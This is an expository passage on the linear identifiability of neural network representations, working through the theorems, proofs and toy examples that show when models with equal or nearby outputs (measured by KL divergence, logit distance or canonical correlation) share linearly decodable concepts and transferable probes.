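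Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for a family of models that includes BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one setting of its parameters can produce a given distribution. Neural networks are not identifiable, because swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs. Roeder and colleagues showed that the outputs still determine the embedding function f up to a linear map.

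### The theorem

Nielsen and colleagues state a version that needs slightly weaker assumptions. Take two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), with the same k outputs and with embeddings of the same length m. Suppose the first satisfies the diversity condition, explained below. Then the two models give equal probabilities for every input x and every output y if and only if some invertible m × m matrix T satisfies

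f(x) = T f′(x) and g(y) = (T⁻¹)ᵀ g′(y)

for every x and y, with the unembeddings centred as before. In other words, the models are linearly equivalent. They may have different architectures and different numbers of layers.

The rotated twin of the toy model illustrated one half of this. If such a T exists, it cancels out of every dot product, so the outputs are equal. The other half, that two models with equal outputs must be related by such a T, is more useful to someone with a probe.

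### The diversity condition

The condition requires that the embeddings of all possible inputs span the whole m-dimensional space, and that the differences between unembeddings span it too. You can check the second requirement by choosing any output as a pivot, subtracting its unembedding from all the others, and seeing whether m of the resulting vectors are linearly independent.

Differences matter here because the softmax depends only on them. k outputs give only k − 1 differences from the pivot, so the condition requires k to be at least m + 1. The toy model has m = 2 and three outputs, which is just enough. With "maybe" as the pivot, the differences are (3, 1) for "yes" and (0, 2) for "no", and neither is a multiple of the other. If the vocabulary contained only "yes" and "no", the single difference would be (3, −1). An embedding could then move any distance along (1, 3), at right angles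 to that difference, without changing either probability, so the outputs would not determine its position along that line.

Language models have more than enough outputs for diversity, because their vocabularies contain far more tokens than their embeddings have numbers. An image classifier with ten classes and embeddings of 512 numbers has too few. Having enough outputs doesn't guarantee diversity, since the differences between unembeddings could still all lie in a smaller subspace. Roeder and colleagues argue that this has probability zero when the weights start out random. Their argument is more convincing for initial weights than for trained ones, but anyone with access to the unembeddings can check by computing the rank of the matrix of their differences.

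### The proof

The proof needs only basic linear algebra.

1. **Take logarithms.** Let Z(x) be the denominator of the first model's softmax and Z′(x) that of the second. Equal probabilities mean that f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − log Z′(x).
2. **Subtract a pivot.** Write the same equation for a pivot output ỹ and subtract it. The denominators don't depend on the output, so they cancel, leaving f(x)·(g(y) − g(ỹ)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(ỹ)). Each side is the log-odds of y against the pivot.
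3. **Stack m equations.** Choose m outputs whose differences from the pivot are linearly independent in the first model. Let D be the matrix with these differences as columns, and D′ the matrix of the second model's differences for the same outputs. Then Dᵀf(x) = D′ᵀf′(x).
4. **Invert.** D is square and its columns are independent, so it has an inverse. Therefore f(x) = T f′(x), with T = (Dᵀ)⁻¹D′ᵀ.
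5. **Show that T is invertible.** Choose m inputs whose embeddings in the first model are independent, and make these embeddings the columns of a matrix F. With F′ as the corresponding matrix for the second model, F = TF′. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and F has rank m, so T and F′ have rank m as well.
6. **Recover the unembeddings.** Put f(x) = T f′(x) into the equation from step 2. The second model's embeddings also span the space, because F′ has rank m, so the equation can hold for every x only if Tᵀ(g(y) − g(ỹ)) = g′(y) − g′(ỹ). Centring the unembeddings then gives the formula in the theorem.

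For an example with numbers, let the toy model be the second model, (f′, g′). Suppose the first has the unembeddings g(yes) = (1, −1), g(no) = (−0.5, 1.5) and g(maybe) = (−0.5, −0.5), and gives the same probabilities as the toy model. After "Paris is in France", the toy model's log-odds against "maybe" are 4 for "yes" and 2 for "no". The first model's embedding must therefore satisfy

1.5f₁ − 0.5f₂ = 4 and 2f₂ = 2

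The only solution is (3, 1). Calculating T from the two sets of unembeddings gives

T = ( 2 1 ; 0 1 )

and T does turn the toy model's embedding (1, 1) into (3, 1).

The formula for T in step 4 contains no inputs, so anyone who knows that two models have equal outputs can compute T from their output layers without running either model. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that any valid choice of pivot and outputs gives the same T. Steps 1 to 4 require the models to agree only on the text in question, so f(x) = T f′(x) holds with the same T on every text where they agree, even if they disagree on others.

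### How a probe carries over

Suppose a probe with weights w and bias b reads a concept from the first model. Its score is

w·f(x) + b = w·(T f′(x)) + b = (Tᵀw)·f′(x) + b

so a probe on the second model with weights w′ = Tᵀw and the same bias gives the same score for every text. (The stretching example earlier used the inverse transpose because its map ran from the old model to the new one. Here T runs from the second model back to the first.) If the concept has C values, the same conversion applies to each weight vector. The softmax then receives the same C scores and returns the same C probabilities.

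The second model therefore linearly encodes every concept that the first does, and the reverse also holds because T is invertible. This includes concepts that nobody has labeled.

In the example, a truth probe on the first model has w = (1, 0) and b = −1. Its converted weights are Tᵀw = (2, 1), the same as those of the toy model's original truth probe.

| Statement | Embedding in first model | Embedding in toy model | Score of (1, 0) on first model | Score of (2, 1) on toy model | Score of (1, 0) on toy model |
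|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rome is in Italy | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Paris is in Peru | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Lima is in Chile | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The weight vector has turned by 27° and more than doubled in length, but the readout is identical. Copying the weights without converting them puts "Paris is in France" exactly on the boundary, as the last column shows.

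The probes of two equivalent models can point much further apart than 27°. For any two non-zero vectors, some invertible T has a transpose that takes the first to the second, so the probes' directions can be unrelated. A low cosine similarity between the probes' weights is therefore no evidence that the models encode different concepts. Comparing the probes' scores on the same texts avoids this problem.

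If the final embeddings of a base model encode a concept linearly and those of its fine-tuned version do not, an auditor can conclude from the theorem, assuming diversity, that the two models give different probabilities for at least one input. Different probabilities don't imply that the concept was lost, because fine-tuning can change many outputs while leaving the concept linearly encoded.

### Other properties that equivalent models share

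Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) asked in *All or None* which linear properties, if they hold in one model, must hold in every model with the same outputs. When the diversity condition holds, the answers follow from the formula for T.

The differences between paired words are a simple case. An invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel, so if g(easy) − g(easiest) is parallel to g(lucky) − g(luckiest) in one model, it is parallel in every equivalent model. Marconato and colleagues show that the two differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" after every text, so the outputs alone determine whether they are parallel. The parallel word pairs that Park and colleagues measured in LLaMA-2 would therefore also appear in any model with LLaMA-2's outputs. Distances, and angles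 between directions that aren't parallel, can differ between equivalent models.

Another shared property concerns relations. Let s be a text and q a phrase that follows it, as "plays" might follow "Jimi Hendrix". The relation is linear if the embedding after the phrase is a linear function of the embedding before it, plus a constant:

f(s followed by q) = R f(s) + r

Substituting f = T f′ gives an equation of the same form for the second model, with T⁻¹RT in place of R and T⁻¹r in place of r. Sakata and colleagues approximated a relation with a similar map, from "Tokyo" to "Japan", but theirs was between hidden states.

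A linear relation also provides a linear probe without any training. Suppose q is the question "Is the text written in English?" The logit of "yes" after text s and question q is f(s followed by q)·g(yes), which equals (Rᵀg(yes))·f(s) + r·g(yes). This is a linear function of f(s), with weight vector Rᵀg(yes) and bias r·g(yes). Together with the corresponding formula for "no", it predicts from f(s) alone which answer would have the higher logit after q.

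Marconato and colleagues also define linear probing this way. The probe must reproduce the model's answer to a question, with the probabilities rescaled to the answers of interest. Their definition doesn't need labels, but it covers fewer concepts than Nielsen and colleagues' definition. The toy model's truth probe gives a different answer for Lima than the model's preference between "yes" and "no", so only Nielsen and colleagues' definition covers the concept the probe measures.

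The theorem would hold even if no model encoded any interesting concept linearly, so it does not explain why models have linear structure. Jiang and colleagues address that separate question with an argument about next-token training.

### What happens without diversity

Marconato and colleagues also proved a more general theorem that doesn't require the diversity condition or embeddings with the same number of dimensions. Under this theorem, equal outputs still imply a linear relation, but only between the parts of the embeddings that affect the outputs, and the other parts can differ in any way.

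They give an example with three outputs whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences all lie along the second axis, so the first entry of an embedding adds the same amount to every logit and cancels in the softmax. A second model can keep the second entry and add a wavy function to the first. The output probabilities stay the same, but no linear map takes one set of embeddings to the other.

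If the first entry held the only record of whether a statement was true, another model could set that entry to zero for every text and still produce the same outputs. The probe would then fail on that model, and an auditor could not tell from the outputs.

Marconato and colleagues use "effective complexity" for the number of embedding dimensions that affect a model's outputs. Two models with equal outputs have the same effective complexity, which cannot exceed the length of the shorter embedding. For instance, if a model with embeddings of 5,120 numbers had exactly the same outputs as one with embeddings of 3,584, at least 1,536 dimensions of the longer embedding would not affect the outputs. A probe on the larger model would carry over to the smaller one if it used only the dimensions that affect the outputs, but it might have no counterpart there if it relied on the others.

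Researchers often plot embeddings along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and these plots often show clear parallel structure. If unused dimensions were common, arbitrary distortions in them could dominate the plots and hide that structure. Marconato and colleagues suggest that either these models happen to satisfy the diversity condition or something about training keeps the distortions small. The first explanation may be enough for the final layer of a language model with a large vocabulary. But one of their examples, Marks and Tegmark's work on true and false statements, used hidden states from a middle layer. Diversity at the output doesn't constrain those states, so the second kind of explanation is probably needed there.

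### Early experiments on separately trained models

The theorem assumes equal outputs, and in 2020 it was an open question how close ordinary training would bring two models to linear equivalence. Roeder and colleagues studied this in four settings. In most of them, they measured similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which reaches 1 when two sets of vectors are linear functions of each other.

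The first demonstration used a small language model with two-dimensional word vectors, trained twice on a billion-word corpus. The two plots of the vectors looked different, but a fitted linear map brought one close to the other.

The second was a simulation designed to meet every assumption. Each point in a plane belonged to one of 18 classes, and the embeddings had two dimensions. Another network of the same architecture generated the labels, so a perfect fit was possible. The correlation between two networks with different random starting weights rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

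The third experiment used small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Given the top part of an image, a network had to pick the matching bottom part from a set of alternatives. Perfect agreement was no longer realistic, but the correlation between pairs of networks rose during training and was higher with more training data and wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

Finally, they ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2 and compared every pair of models at the last layer and three earlier ones. The last layers were the most similar, as one would expect if the softmax constrains the final embedding more than earlier vectors.

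The GPT-2 comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't fit the theorem closely. The four models have embeddings of different lengths, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Roeder and colleagues also reduced each set of vectors to between 16 and 768 principal components before comparing them, because noisy dimensions can produce spuriously high correlations. Stretching a space changes which directions vary most, so two equivalent models could yield different components and a score below 1. The reduction could also remove a concept that depends on a low-variance direction. The experiments related similarity to training time, data and network size. They didn't establish how much two models' outputs can differ before the linear relation fails, or test whether the models shared any particular concept.

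### Where the theorem stops

**Both models must have the same set of possible outputs.** Language models with different vocabularies assign probabilities to different sets of tokens, so the equations in the proof can't be written for every token. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of their result holds for the tokens two vocabularies share, but they have not proved it.

Every linear concept carries over only if the two models' embeddings have the same length. If the lengths differ, only the more limited result about the contributing parts applies.

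**The theorem covers only the last layer.** The proof relies on the logits being linear in f(x), and they are not linear in earlier hidden states. For example, a network could cube every entry of a hidden state at one layer and take cube roots at the next. Its outputs would match those of a network that skipped both steps, but its cubed hidden state would not be linearly related to the other network's hidden state. After the cubing, a linear probe could no longer determine exactly whether two of the original entries add up to more than 1. Most of the language-model probes described so far read middle layers, so equal outputs would not guarantee that those probes have counterparts in a second model.

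**The probabilities must be exactly equal.** A copy whose weights someone has rewritten without changing its function meets this requirement, but separately trained models almost never do. Marconato and colleagues consider an idealised case in which two models have enough capacity to learn the true distribution of text and training finds the best possible fit, so both give the same probabilities and the theorem applies. Even with perfect training, real models could not match the true distribution exactly, because a fixed embedding length limits which distributions they can represent and the softmax gives every continuation a nonzero probability, including those that never occur in real text.

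The proof itself can also amplify small errors. Step 1 takes logarithms, which can turn a tiny change in an unlikely token's probability into a large change in its log-probability, as with "maybe" in the earlier KL divergence example. Inverting D in step 4 can then enlarge the error further, especially along directions in which the unembeddings barely differ.

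## How to measure the closeness of two models

To apply the theorem about equal outputs to two real models, an auditor needs to know how much the models can disagree, which depends on how the auditor measures disagreement. A small enough logit distance guarantees that the embeddings are nearly linear functions of each other, but a KL divergence above zero, however small, doesn't by itself guarantee anything about them.

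### Why KL divergence is the natural first choice

Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p′(y|x) over texts x and the tokens y that follow them. If the tokens came from another model with probabilities p, then on average

KL(p‖p′) = (cross-entropy of p′) − (cross-entropy of p)

The last term does not depend on the model being trained, so any change that lowers the loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. When the KL divergence is zero, the two models agree and the theorem applies. A KL divergence of 0.0001 might therefore seem to imply that the embeddings are very nearly linearly related.

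Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this is wrong by constructing pairs of models:

1. Take a model whose unembeddings all have the same length r and point in different directions. Let each input's embedding be closer in angle to one unembedding than to any other, so that this output is the most likely.
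2. Make a second model by reassigning the unembeddings among the outputs.
3. Move each embedding along with its most likely output, keeping its length and its angle to that output's unembedding.
4. Increase r in both models and leave the embeddings where they are.

The top output's lead over each of the others grows in proportion to r, so its probability approaches 1 in both models. The other probabilities shrink exponentially, while their log-ratios between the two models grow at most in proportion to r. KL divergence is the sum of the log-ratios, each weighted by the corresponding probability, so it goes to zero. But the embeddings have not changed since step 3, and for a suitable reassignment no linear map takes one set to the other.

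An example with four classes and two-dimensional embeddings is enough to show this. Suppose each of two image classifiers gives all photographs of a class the same embedding, and the unembedding of each class is r times that embedding.

| Class | Embedding in first model | Embedding in second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

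The embeddings of cats and cars add up to zero in the first model and to (1, 1) in the second. A linear map always sends zero to zero, so no linear map can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's.

The second model has also lost a concept. In the first, the line f₁ + f₂ = 0 separates the animals from the vehicles. In the second, cats are opposite dogs and cars are opposite ships, so no line can separate the two groups, just as none could separate the black and white discs in Othello. Yet the outputs become almost indistinguishable by KL divergence as r grows, if all four classes are equally common:

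| r | Probability of the right class, both models | KL divergence | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 17.0 |

The models differ only in how they rank the wrong answers. Given a cat, the first assigns a higher probability to "dog" than to "car", and the second does the reverse. KL divergence gives this difference less and less weight, while logit distance gives it more.

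Nielsen and colleagues built a simulation in which they raised the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18. The KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings never rose above 0.001. They also proved that if each input in a dataset has only one label, two models can both bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related. A similar mismatch is also possible in language models, because often only a few next tokens are plausible and the rest of the vocabulary shares very little probability.

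### Do trained networks behave like this?

The construction shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. To look for them, the 2025 study trained classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10. Each class formed a cluster, and some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run. But the order of the clusters varied. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

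This is the same kind of reshuffling as in the construction, but here nobody arranged it. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, roughly half of that between a perfectly confident classifier and uniform guessing among ten classes, so this is not an example of dissimilar embeddings with a tiny KL divergence. Two dimensions also force ten clusters to line up around a circle, where their order matters a great deal. Language models have thousands of dimensions, which leave much more room, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

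In a second, more encouraging experiment, the researchers trained networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. They trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar outputs and embeddings, and varied less from run to run. This agrees with what Roeder and colleagues had seen on photographs. Part of the effect may be due to wider networks fitting the data better.

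In this experiment, the researchers measured the distance between the two models' outputs by dividing log-probabilities by how much they vary, comparing them, and taking the largest discrepancy. They proved that a small distance implies similar representations, but the guarantee is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2m), where m is the number of embedding dimensions. For two-dimensional embeddings the limit is 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 pair was well above it at about 1.55. For 4,096-dimensional embeddings the limit would be 0.00012. Their 2026 paper replaced this measure with logit distance, which is simpler.

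### Logit distance

The logit distance d between two models is defined by

d² = average over x of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

where u(x) and u′(x) are the two lists of centred logits. For each text one subtracts the lists entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. One then averages over texts and takes the square root.

The centred logits are log-probabilities with their mean subtracted:

u(x)_y = log p(y|x) − (mean of log p(y′|x) over all k outputs y′)

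Anyone who has the full list of output probabilities can therefore compute logit distance without access to the embeddings. For a single text, Nielsen and colleagues also write it in terms of log-odds:

‖u − u′‖² = (1/2k) Σᵢ Σⱼ ( log(pⱼ/pᵢ) − log(p′ⱼ/p′ᵢ) )²

The sum gives every pair of outputs equal weight, however unlikely the outputs are. Statisticians who work with compositions, such as the proportions of minerals in a rock, call this the Aitchison distance.

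Take three outputs with probabilities p = (0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001), and let p′ be the same list with the last two swapped. Their KL divergence is

0.0009·log 9 − 0.0001·log 9 = 0.0018 nats

(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) The centred logits are (5.41, −1.61, −3.80) for p and (5.41, −3.80, −1.61) for p′. They differ by log 9, or about 2.20, in the second and third entries, so the logit distance is 2.20 × √2 = 3.1. A user who sees only the most likely output would never notice the swap, even though p assigns the second output nine times the probability of the third and p′ reverses that ratio.

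Logit distance is a metric, which means that it behaves like ordinary distance in three ways:

- It is zero only if the models agree. Equal log-odds for all pairs, together with the fact that probabilities add up to 1, fix every probability. (The models may still differ on inputs that never occur.)
- It is the same in both directions, unlike KL divergence.
- It obeys the triangle inequality. If a fine-tuned model is at distance 3 from its base, and a later version is at distance 4 from the fine-tuned model, the later version is at most 7 from the base. This follows from the triangle inequality for ordinary Euclidean distance, with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to handle the average over texts.

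The third property, which KL divergence lacks, is useful to anyone who tracks a probe through a series of releases. Logit distance can be infinite if the logits are unbounded, but it is finite if every probability stays above some fixed positive number.

The Euclidean distance between two models' centred logits depends on the vocabulary size, k, because it adds up squared differences over all tokens. If each of 128,000 centred logits differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1 × √128,000, or about 36. Dividing by √k gives the typical difference per token, which is easier to interpret.

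### What KL divergence can say about logit distance

Two inequalities from the 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues connect the measures. The first holds for any two models of the softmax form:

d² ≥ 2·KL

The logarithm of the softmax's denominator is a curved function of the logits, and KL divergence is the gap between this function and its tangent plane. The function's curvature is never more than 1 in any direction, so the KL divergence is at most half the squared distance between the logits. A logit distance of 0.1 therefore implies a KL divergence of at most 0.005.

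The second inequality goes the other way and needs an extra assumption. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ on every input, where τ is less than 1/3, then

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

In the proof, KL divergence is a sum of terms p′(r log r − r + 1), where r = p/p′ is now the ratio of an output's two probabilities. None of these terms is negative. The squared log-ratio, (log r)², is at most 4(log τ)²(r log r − r + 1). The weight p′ may be as small as τ, so dividing by it gives the factor 1/τ.

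That factor makes the inequality almost useless for language models. With k tokens the smallest probability can't exceed 1/k, so τ = 1/k is the most favourable case. For 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, the constant is

4 × 11.76² × 128,000 ≈ 71 million

Guaranteeing a typical logit difference of at most 0.1 per token, or a squared logit distance of at most 1,280, requires a KL divergence below 0.000018. Even this threshold is unrealistic, because it assumes a smallest probability of 1/k, which means that both models assign every token the same probability on every text. With a smallest probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the constant is about 2 × 10¹³ and the KL divergence would have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

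A better proof could not tighten the bound much. Suppose there are two outputs, and the unlikely one has probability 2τ in one model and τ in the other. As τ shrinks, the KL divergence falls to about 0.39τ, but the squared logit distance stays near 0.24. The constant in any such bound must therefore grow at least as fast as 1/τ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, has the same problem. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the bound "fails to provide nontrivial control in practice".

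There is a version for the case in which only the first model has a known floor τ. For a single text it reads

‖u − u′‖² ≤ (12 (log τ)² / τ)·KL + (9/τ²)·KL²

It does not survive averaging, because a small average KL divergence is compatible with an enormous average of its square.

Models that are close in KL divergence may still often have similar embeddings. The 2026 paper notes that other researchers have observed linear similarity after ordinary cross-entropy training, and suggests that something other than closeness in KL divergence, perhaps the early phase of training, may be responsible. But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar embeddings, so an auditor has to examine the embeddings or compute the logit distance.

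### Mean canonical correlation

To state what a small logit distance guarantees, we need a score for how nearly linear the relation between two sets of embeddings is. The usual one is the mean canonical correlation. Choose a direction a in the first model and a direction b in the second so that the numbers a·f(x) and b·f′(x) are as highly correlated as possible across texts. That correlation is ρ₁. Then look for the next best pair, using only readings uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on until there are m correlations. Their mean is the score. In matrix form, they are the singular values of

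Σ_ff^(−1/2) Σ_ff′ Σ_f′f′^(−1/2)

where Σ_ff and Σ_f′f′ are the covariance matrices of the two sets of embeddings and Σ_ff′ is the matrix of covariances between them. An invertible linear map applied to either set changes nothing, so linearly equivalent models score 1.

In the example with cats and cars, the correlations are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5. In both models, the direction (1, −1) gives a reading of 1 for cats and ships and −1 for dogs and cars. The direction (1, 1), which separates animals from vehicles in the first model, has no linear counterpart in the second.

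Nielsen and colleagues prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m·μ_m)

The number μ_m is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. This k × k matrix has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, because the logits are linear functions of m numbers. Each eigenvalue measures how much the logits vary from text to text in one direction. The bound depends on μ_m because a second model can drop a direction in which the logits hardly vary and still be very close to the first in logit distance. The same bound holds for the unembeddings.

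For the four classes, both eigenvalues are r² and d² is 2r². The bound is therefore 1 − 2r²/(2r²) = 0 whatever the value of r, so making the models more confident doesn't raise it. A bound of 0 gives no useful guarantee, but a strong guarantee would be wrong, since the true score is 0.5.

A single neglected direction can make the bound vacuous for a model with thousands of them. The proof passes through a sharper inequality, which an auditor would do better to use:

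Σᵢ (1 − ρᵢ²)·μᵢ ≤ d²

Here the correlations and the eigenvalues are both ordered from largest to smallest. Informally, 1 − ρᵢ² is the share of the variation that the second model fails to reproduce. Suppose m is 100, ninety of the eigenvalues are 10, ten are 0.01, and d² is 1. The simple bound gives 1 − 1/(100 × 0.01) = 0. Under the sharper inequality, the second model could lose the ten weak directions entirely, which would account for only 0.1 of d². The remaining 0.9 would allow it to lose 9% of the variation in one strong direction. The mean canonical correlation is then at least about 0.90.

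Unlike the theorem about equal outputs, the sharper inequality also covers embeddings of different lengths. If the second model's embeddings have m′ numbers, with m′ < m, then at least m − m′ correlations are zero. The squared logit distance is therefore at least the sum of the m − m′ smallest eigenvalues, however well the second model is trained.

The mean canonical correlation can be high even when the second model has lost a concept. If a model has 4,096 directions and a second model loses one of them completely, the mean only falls to 0.9998. Using too few texts can also inflate the score. With 8,000 texts and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, two unrelated models would typically show 193 perfect correlations, because centring leaves only 7,999 dimensions and the models' 2 × 4,096 directions must overlap in 193 of them. The comparison therefore needs many times more texts than dimensions.

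### Why canonical correlation is not enough

Linear equivalence requires a linear relation between the two models' embeddings and a matching change in their unembeddings. Canonical correlation compares only one of these sets at a time, so it cannot test whether the changes match. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has five outputs and two-dimensional embeddings. Its unembeddings point at 0°, 90°, 180°, 225° and 315°, and its embeddings form clusters at the same angles. A second model has the same embeddings rotated 45° anticlockwise and the same unembeddings rotated 45° clockwise.

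Each set is a rotation of the original, so the mean canonical correlation is 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings. But the two rotations differ by a quarter turn, so the second model assigns inputs to different outputs. Inputs that the first model assigns to output 1 are assigned to output 2 by the second, and those that the first assigns to output 2 are assigned to output 3.

The embeddings in this example differ by a rotation, so every linear probe on one model has an exact counterpart on the other. The example is therefore not a problem for someone who only wants to read a concept. But the models behave completely differently, which matters for conclusions that also involve outputs, such as which tokens a steering vector will make more likely.

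In another of their examples, the two models have identical embeddings and a KL divergence of only 0.002, but the unembeddings score 0.67. The first model is undecided between outputs 5 and 6 on some inputs, and between 7 and 8 on others. The second model swaps the unembeddings within each pair, which hardly changes the output probabilities for an input that lies halfway between them.

### The linear identifiability dissimilarity

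To check embeddings and unembeddings together, Nielsen and colleagues go back to the map T = (Dᵀ)⁻¹D′ᵀ from the proof for equal outputs, which depends only on the unembeddings of a pivot and m other outputs. When the models don't agree exactly, different choices of outputs give different maps, none of which needs to fit. The linear identifiability dissimilarity, d_rep, is the root mean square of the error

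‖f(x) − T f′(x)‖

over all texts, all pivots and all sets of m other outputs. It requires every possible D to be invertible, which is stronger than the diversity condition. It is zero exactly when the logit distance is zero.

Unlike canonical correlation, d_rep uses a T determined by the unembeddings rather than fitted to the embeddings. In the example with mismatched rotations, the prediction therefore fails and d_rep is well above zero.

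For the four classes, there are twelve choices of a pivot and two other outputs. With "cat" as the pivot, "dog" and "car" give

T = ( 0.5 −0.5 ; −1.5 −0.5 )

which sends the second model's cat embedding, (1, 0), to (0.5, −1.5) instead of (1, 0). The mean squared error of this map over the four classes is 1.5. The other choices give the same figure, so d_rep is √1.5 = 1.22, more than the length of the embeddings themselves. It does not depend on r.

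Logit distance limits this measure too:

d_rep ≤ √(2m/(k − 1)) · d / σ_min

The smallest singular value of a matrix D is the shortest length its transpose can give a vector of length 1, and σ_min is the smallest such value over all choices of outputs. If σ_min is small, the unembeddings of some outputs barely differ in some direction, so an embedding can move far in that direction with little effect on those outputs' log-odds. For the four classes, σ_min is 0.874r and the bound is 1.87, compared with the true value of 1.22.

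In a language model, σ_min is likely to be tiny, because two tokens with nearly identical unembeddings are enough to bring it close to zero, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens probably contains such a pair. Finding σ_min by checking every set of outputs is also infeasible. Even with 100 outputs and 50 dimensions, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ sets for each pivot, so Nielsen and colleagues estimated d_rep from 200 random sets per pivot. One should also compare d_rep with the typical length of f(x), because doubling the first model's embeddings and halving its unembeddings doubles d_rep without changing any output.

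Under all these guarantees, a small logit distance rules out large differences between the representations. A large logit distance doesn't imply that the representations differ much, because it may be due to random variation among tokens that neither model would ever produce. The next section covers the guarantee for an individual concept, which doesn't depend on μ_m or σ_min.

### Measuring logit distance in practice

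The first step is to choose which texts to average over. Every guarantee applies to the distribution those texts come from, so they should resemble the texts the probe will run on, cut off at the token where the probe is applied. If the logits differ by 100 on one text in 10,000, those texts add only 100²/10,000 = 1 to the squared distance, so rare but important texts need a separate distance. For a probe that detects harmful requests, it makes sense to compute one distance on harmful requests and another on ordinary ones. Positions within a document resemble each other, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole documents.

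Next, the logits must be centred separately for each text by subtracting their mean over the vocabulary. Raw logits and log-probabilities give the same result after this step. Without it, a constant offset of 0.1 between two models' logits would look like a distance of 36 over 128,000 tokens, even though it doesn't change any probability. Both lists must have the same tokens in the same order and use the same softmax temperature. Unused entries that pad the vocabulary should be removed from both before centring.

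Rounding the logits can substantially change the measured distance. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If most of a model's logits fall in that range, the distance between its rounded and unrounded logits is about 13. Computing the output layer in 32-bit arithmetic is safer.

Many commercial interfaces return only the few most likely tokens, which is not enough to calculate the logit distance. Centring requires the mean log-probability of the whole vocabulary, and an unseen token could have any probability below the lowest one shown. The tokens that appear in both models' lists still give a lower bound on the distance for a given text. This bound is the length of the vector of differences between the two models' log-probabilities, centred over those shared tokens alone.

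Such a bound can show that two models are far apart, but not that they are close. In the swap example, if the interface returned only the top two outputs, the two models would have just one returned output in common, and the lower bound would be zero instead of 3.1. An auditor could estimate the distance by spreading the leftover probability evenly over the missing tokens, but this assumes away the differences that logit distance is meant to detect. Twenty log-probabilities give only nineteen log-odds per text, while the embedding may have 4,096 numbers. The auditor therefore needs full logits from the developer, or access to the vectors to test the probe directly.

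## The guarantee that a small logit distance preserves linear concepts

A linear probe on the final embedding is always a weighted sum of the model's logits, plus a constant. In the toy model the truth probe had weights (2, 1) and bias −1, and for every statement its score equals

⅔·u(yes) + ⅙·u(no) − ⅚·u(maybe) − 1

After "Paris is in France" the logits are 2, 0 and −2, so the weighted sum is 4/3 + 0 + 5/3 − 1 = 2, the same score as before. No token in this vocabulary stands for truth, but the three logits together determine the probe's score. If a second model has nearly the same logits, the same weighted sum will give nearly the same score in that model. Nielsen and colleagues prove a precise version of this.

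### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a concept with C values is linearly encoded in f. Its weight vectors are the columns of an m × C matrix W, and its biases are b. The unembeddings are the columns of the m × k matrix L. If they span the space, which the diversity condition guarantees, then each weight vector is a combination of unembeddings:

W = LA

The k × C matrix A contains the concept weights, one number for each output and each value of the concept. For the truth probe, these are the ⅔, ⅙ and −⅚ above. The theorem concerns the best linear probe on a second model with the same outputs:

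min over W′, b′ of the average KL( concept ‖ softmax(W′ᵀf′(x) + b′) ) ≤ ½ ‖A‖² d²

Here d is the logit distance, the root mean square distance between the two models' centred logits. ‖A‖ is the operator norm of A, the greatest length a unit vector can have after multiplication by Aᵀ.

The proof has three steps.

1. **The softmax inequality.** The KL divergence between two softmax outputs is at most half the squared distance between the scores that went into them. This is the inequality that gave d² ≥ 2·KL for whole models, applied now to the C scores of the concept.
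2. **The substitution.** Give the second model the weights W′ = L′A and keep the biases. The first model's scores are Wᵀf(x) + b = AᵀLᵀf(x) + b = Aᵀu(x) + b, and the second model's are Aᵀu′(x) + b. The biases cancel, and the scores differ by Aᵀ(u(x) − u′(x)).
3. **The operator norm.** The length of Aᵀ(u(x) − u′(x)) is at most ‖A‖ times the length of u(x) − u′(x). Squaring, halving and averaging over inputs gives ½‖A‖²d². The best probe on the second model does at least as well as this one.

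When d is zero the error is zero, which agrees with the result for models with equal outputs.

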